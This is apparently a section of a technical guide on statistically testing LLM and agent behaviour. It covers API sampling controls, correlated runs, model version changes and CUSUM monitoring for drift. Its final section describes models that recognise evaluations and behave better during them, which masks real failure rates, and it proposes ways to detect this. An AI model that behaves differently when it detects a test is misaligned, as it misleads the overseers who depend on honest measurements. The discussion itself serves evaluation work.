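Noise does not invalidate a count if it affects runs at random. Suppose the probability of "yes" in each run is equally likely to be 0.48 or 0.52, independently of the other runs. Each run then has an overall probability of 0.5 of producing "yes", and the usual sample sizes apply.

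Server load can bias the comparison if it differs between the two conditions. If a tester runs prompt A at night and prompt B at noon, a difference in batch sizes can look like an effect of the prompt. Sending the two prompts in random order prevents this. The verdict then applies to the average over the loads that occurred during the test.

Batch-invariant kernels give exact repeatability, but only for one implementation. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A company that tests a model in deterministic mode and deploys it in the faster mode has therefore tested a slightly different system from the one it deploys.

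### Controls in commercial APIs

Customers who reach a model through a provider's API cannot choose the kernels and must rely on the provider's settings. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page still included a seed, but marked it as deprecated and offered only a "best effort" at repeatable sampling. The page also listed the temperature and the log probabilities of up to 20 candidates per token, though not every model supported them.

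*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested fixed seeds on OpenAI's API across thousands of completions. Divergences were rare and concentrated at a few token positions. So a seed can make paired runs more alike, but a tester cannot assume both runs used the same random numbers throughout.

Anthropic has restricted these controls further. According to LiteLLM, a project that provides a common interface to many models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, so a tester who requests temperature zero gets the default without noticing.

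A fixed temperature is the same for the tester and the users, but they may still choose different levels of reasoning effort, which also change the distribution. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, users cannot turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5. The final answer therefore depends on a long text that the model generates first, so the two-answer formula no longer predicts how temperature would affect the answer.

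The guide also describes an optional setting that sends refused requests to another model. With this setting on, a sample can mix answers from two models. The test should use the setting if the deployed product does. Otherwise, the tester should leave it off and count refusals as a separate outcome.

### Dependent runs

Runs can influence each other even if the model never changes. An agent that keeps notes between tasks may repeat an earlier mistake, and a refund issued in one run changes the database used in the next. Some applications store whole answers and return them when a prompt is repeated, so ten runs of the same prompt contain only one draw from the model. Reusing computations for the start of a prompt is less harmful because the model still generates each answer anew.

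Suppose runs come in independent groups of m, such as sessions that share a memory, and two runs in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of the overall average is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent runs. For groups of 10 with ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and so the tester needs 1.9 times as many runs. By the normal approximation, estimating a probability near 0.5 to within 0.05 takes 385 independent runs, but 730 runs in such groups. Large groups are much worse. With the same correlation, 1,000 runs in a single group are worth about ten independent ones.

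The best way to remove dependence between runs is to clear the agent's memory and restore the database before each one. OpenAI's API also lets users of GPT-5.6 and later models switch off prompt caching. The tester can then check whether any dependence remains by comparing the averages of different groups of runs. If the probability being estimated is 0.5, averages of ten independent runs have a standard deviation of 0.158. A correlation of 0.1 between runs raises it to 0.218.

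If the tester cannot remove the dependence, Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the group averages, provided the groups are independent of each other. Estimating one probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes 738 groups, or 7,380 runs in groups of ten. This guarantee holds for any correlation within the groups. When comparing two prompts, the tester should run both in every group, because anything that shifts both probabilities equally does not change the difference between them.

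An agent's environment is harder to reset. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not stop a web page or a database row from changing. They recommend replaying recorded tool outputs when testing whether behaviour is reproducible. The result then applies to the recorded environment and does not show how the agent would react to a page that has since changed.

### Updates and change detection

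A statistical verdict applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. When a provider updates the model, the old error probabilities do not apply to the new version, even if the name stays the same. The simplest protection is a pinned version, a model ID that always refers to the same weights. Anthropic states that from the 4.6 generation on, it does not change the weights or configuration behind a model ID. OpenAI's page lists dated versions of many older models, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but none for GPT-6.

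Pinned versions also expire. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 has a shutdown date of December 11, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model of that name was released on June 9, 2026, is already classed as "legacy", and may be retired a year after its release. Anyone who depends on a verdict therefore has to plan to repeat the test.

A model's outputs can change even when its weights are fixed, because the servers running it can change. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes faults in Anthropic's serving system that made Claude's answers worse. One fault sent requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to reach the same server, so the bad answers came in clusters.

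To notice such changes, an operator can keep running a small number of tests every day. Suppose the original test found that an agent fails in 5% of runs, and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 10%. The CUSUM procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, works as follows:

1. Start with a score of 0.
2. After each failure, add ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.693. After each success, subtract ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.054.
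3. If the score falls below 0, set it back to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

Step 2 uses the same log-likelihood ratio as Wald's test. The reset in step 3 stops a long good record from hiding a recent change. Without it, the score would be around −167 after 10,000 runs with a failure rate of 5%. If the rate then rose to 10%, the score would take about 8,000 more runs to return to 0.

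A monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the guarantee is about how often false alarms occur. If runs are independent and the failure rate stays at 5%, a threshold of h = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 gives an average of at least 10,000 runs before a false alarm. With this threshold, a rise to 10% takes roughly 450 runs to detect, and a rise to 30% takes about 55.

The betting audit for fairness can become a monitor in the same way, by resetting the sceptic's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 10,000 gives the same limit on false alarms. This version can track the gap between two prompts' probabilities even when neither is known.

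*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. A CUSUM monitor tuned to a drop of this size, with the same threshold, would need about 30 questions to detect it. Smaller changes cost more to detect. At the illustrative price of $2.20 per agent task, the 450 runs needed to detect a doubled failure rate cost about $1,000, and the agent is already failing twice as often during those runs. After an alarm or an announced update, the tester has to repeat the original test on new runs.

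### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 60% of test tasks and never fails on those. Its measured failure rate is then 4%, which falls within a 5% limit.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in November 2026, describes more signs than before that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Such detection makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model behaves better during tests, though it does not prove it.

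One fix is to build test tasks from real requests, with realistic files and tools. Another is to check a sample of runs from actual use, where the law and users' privacy allow it. A tester can also compare the two sources with a conformance test, treating "test" and "real use" as the two conditions. The tasks must be similar, because a gap could otherwise reflect a difference in difficulty. If the model fails much more often in real use on comparable tasks, the test results are not a safe guide to deployment. If the rates match, the comparison still covers only the chosen observables, and it can miss a rare failure that the model avoids only when it detects a test.
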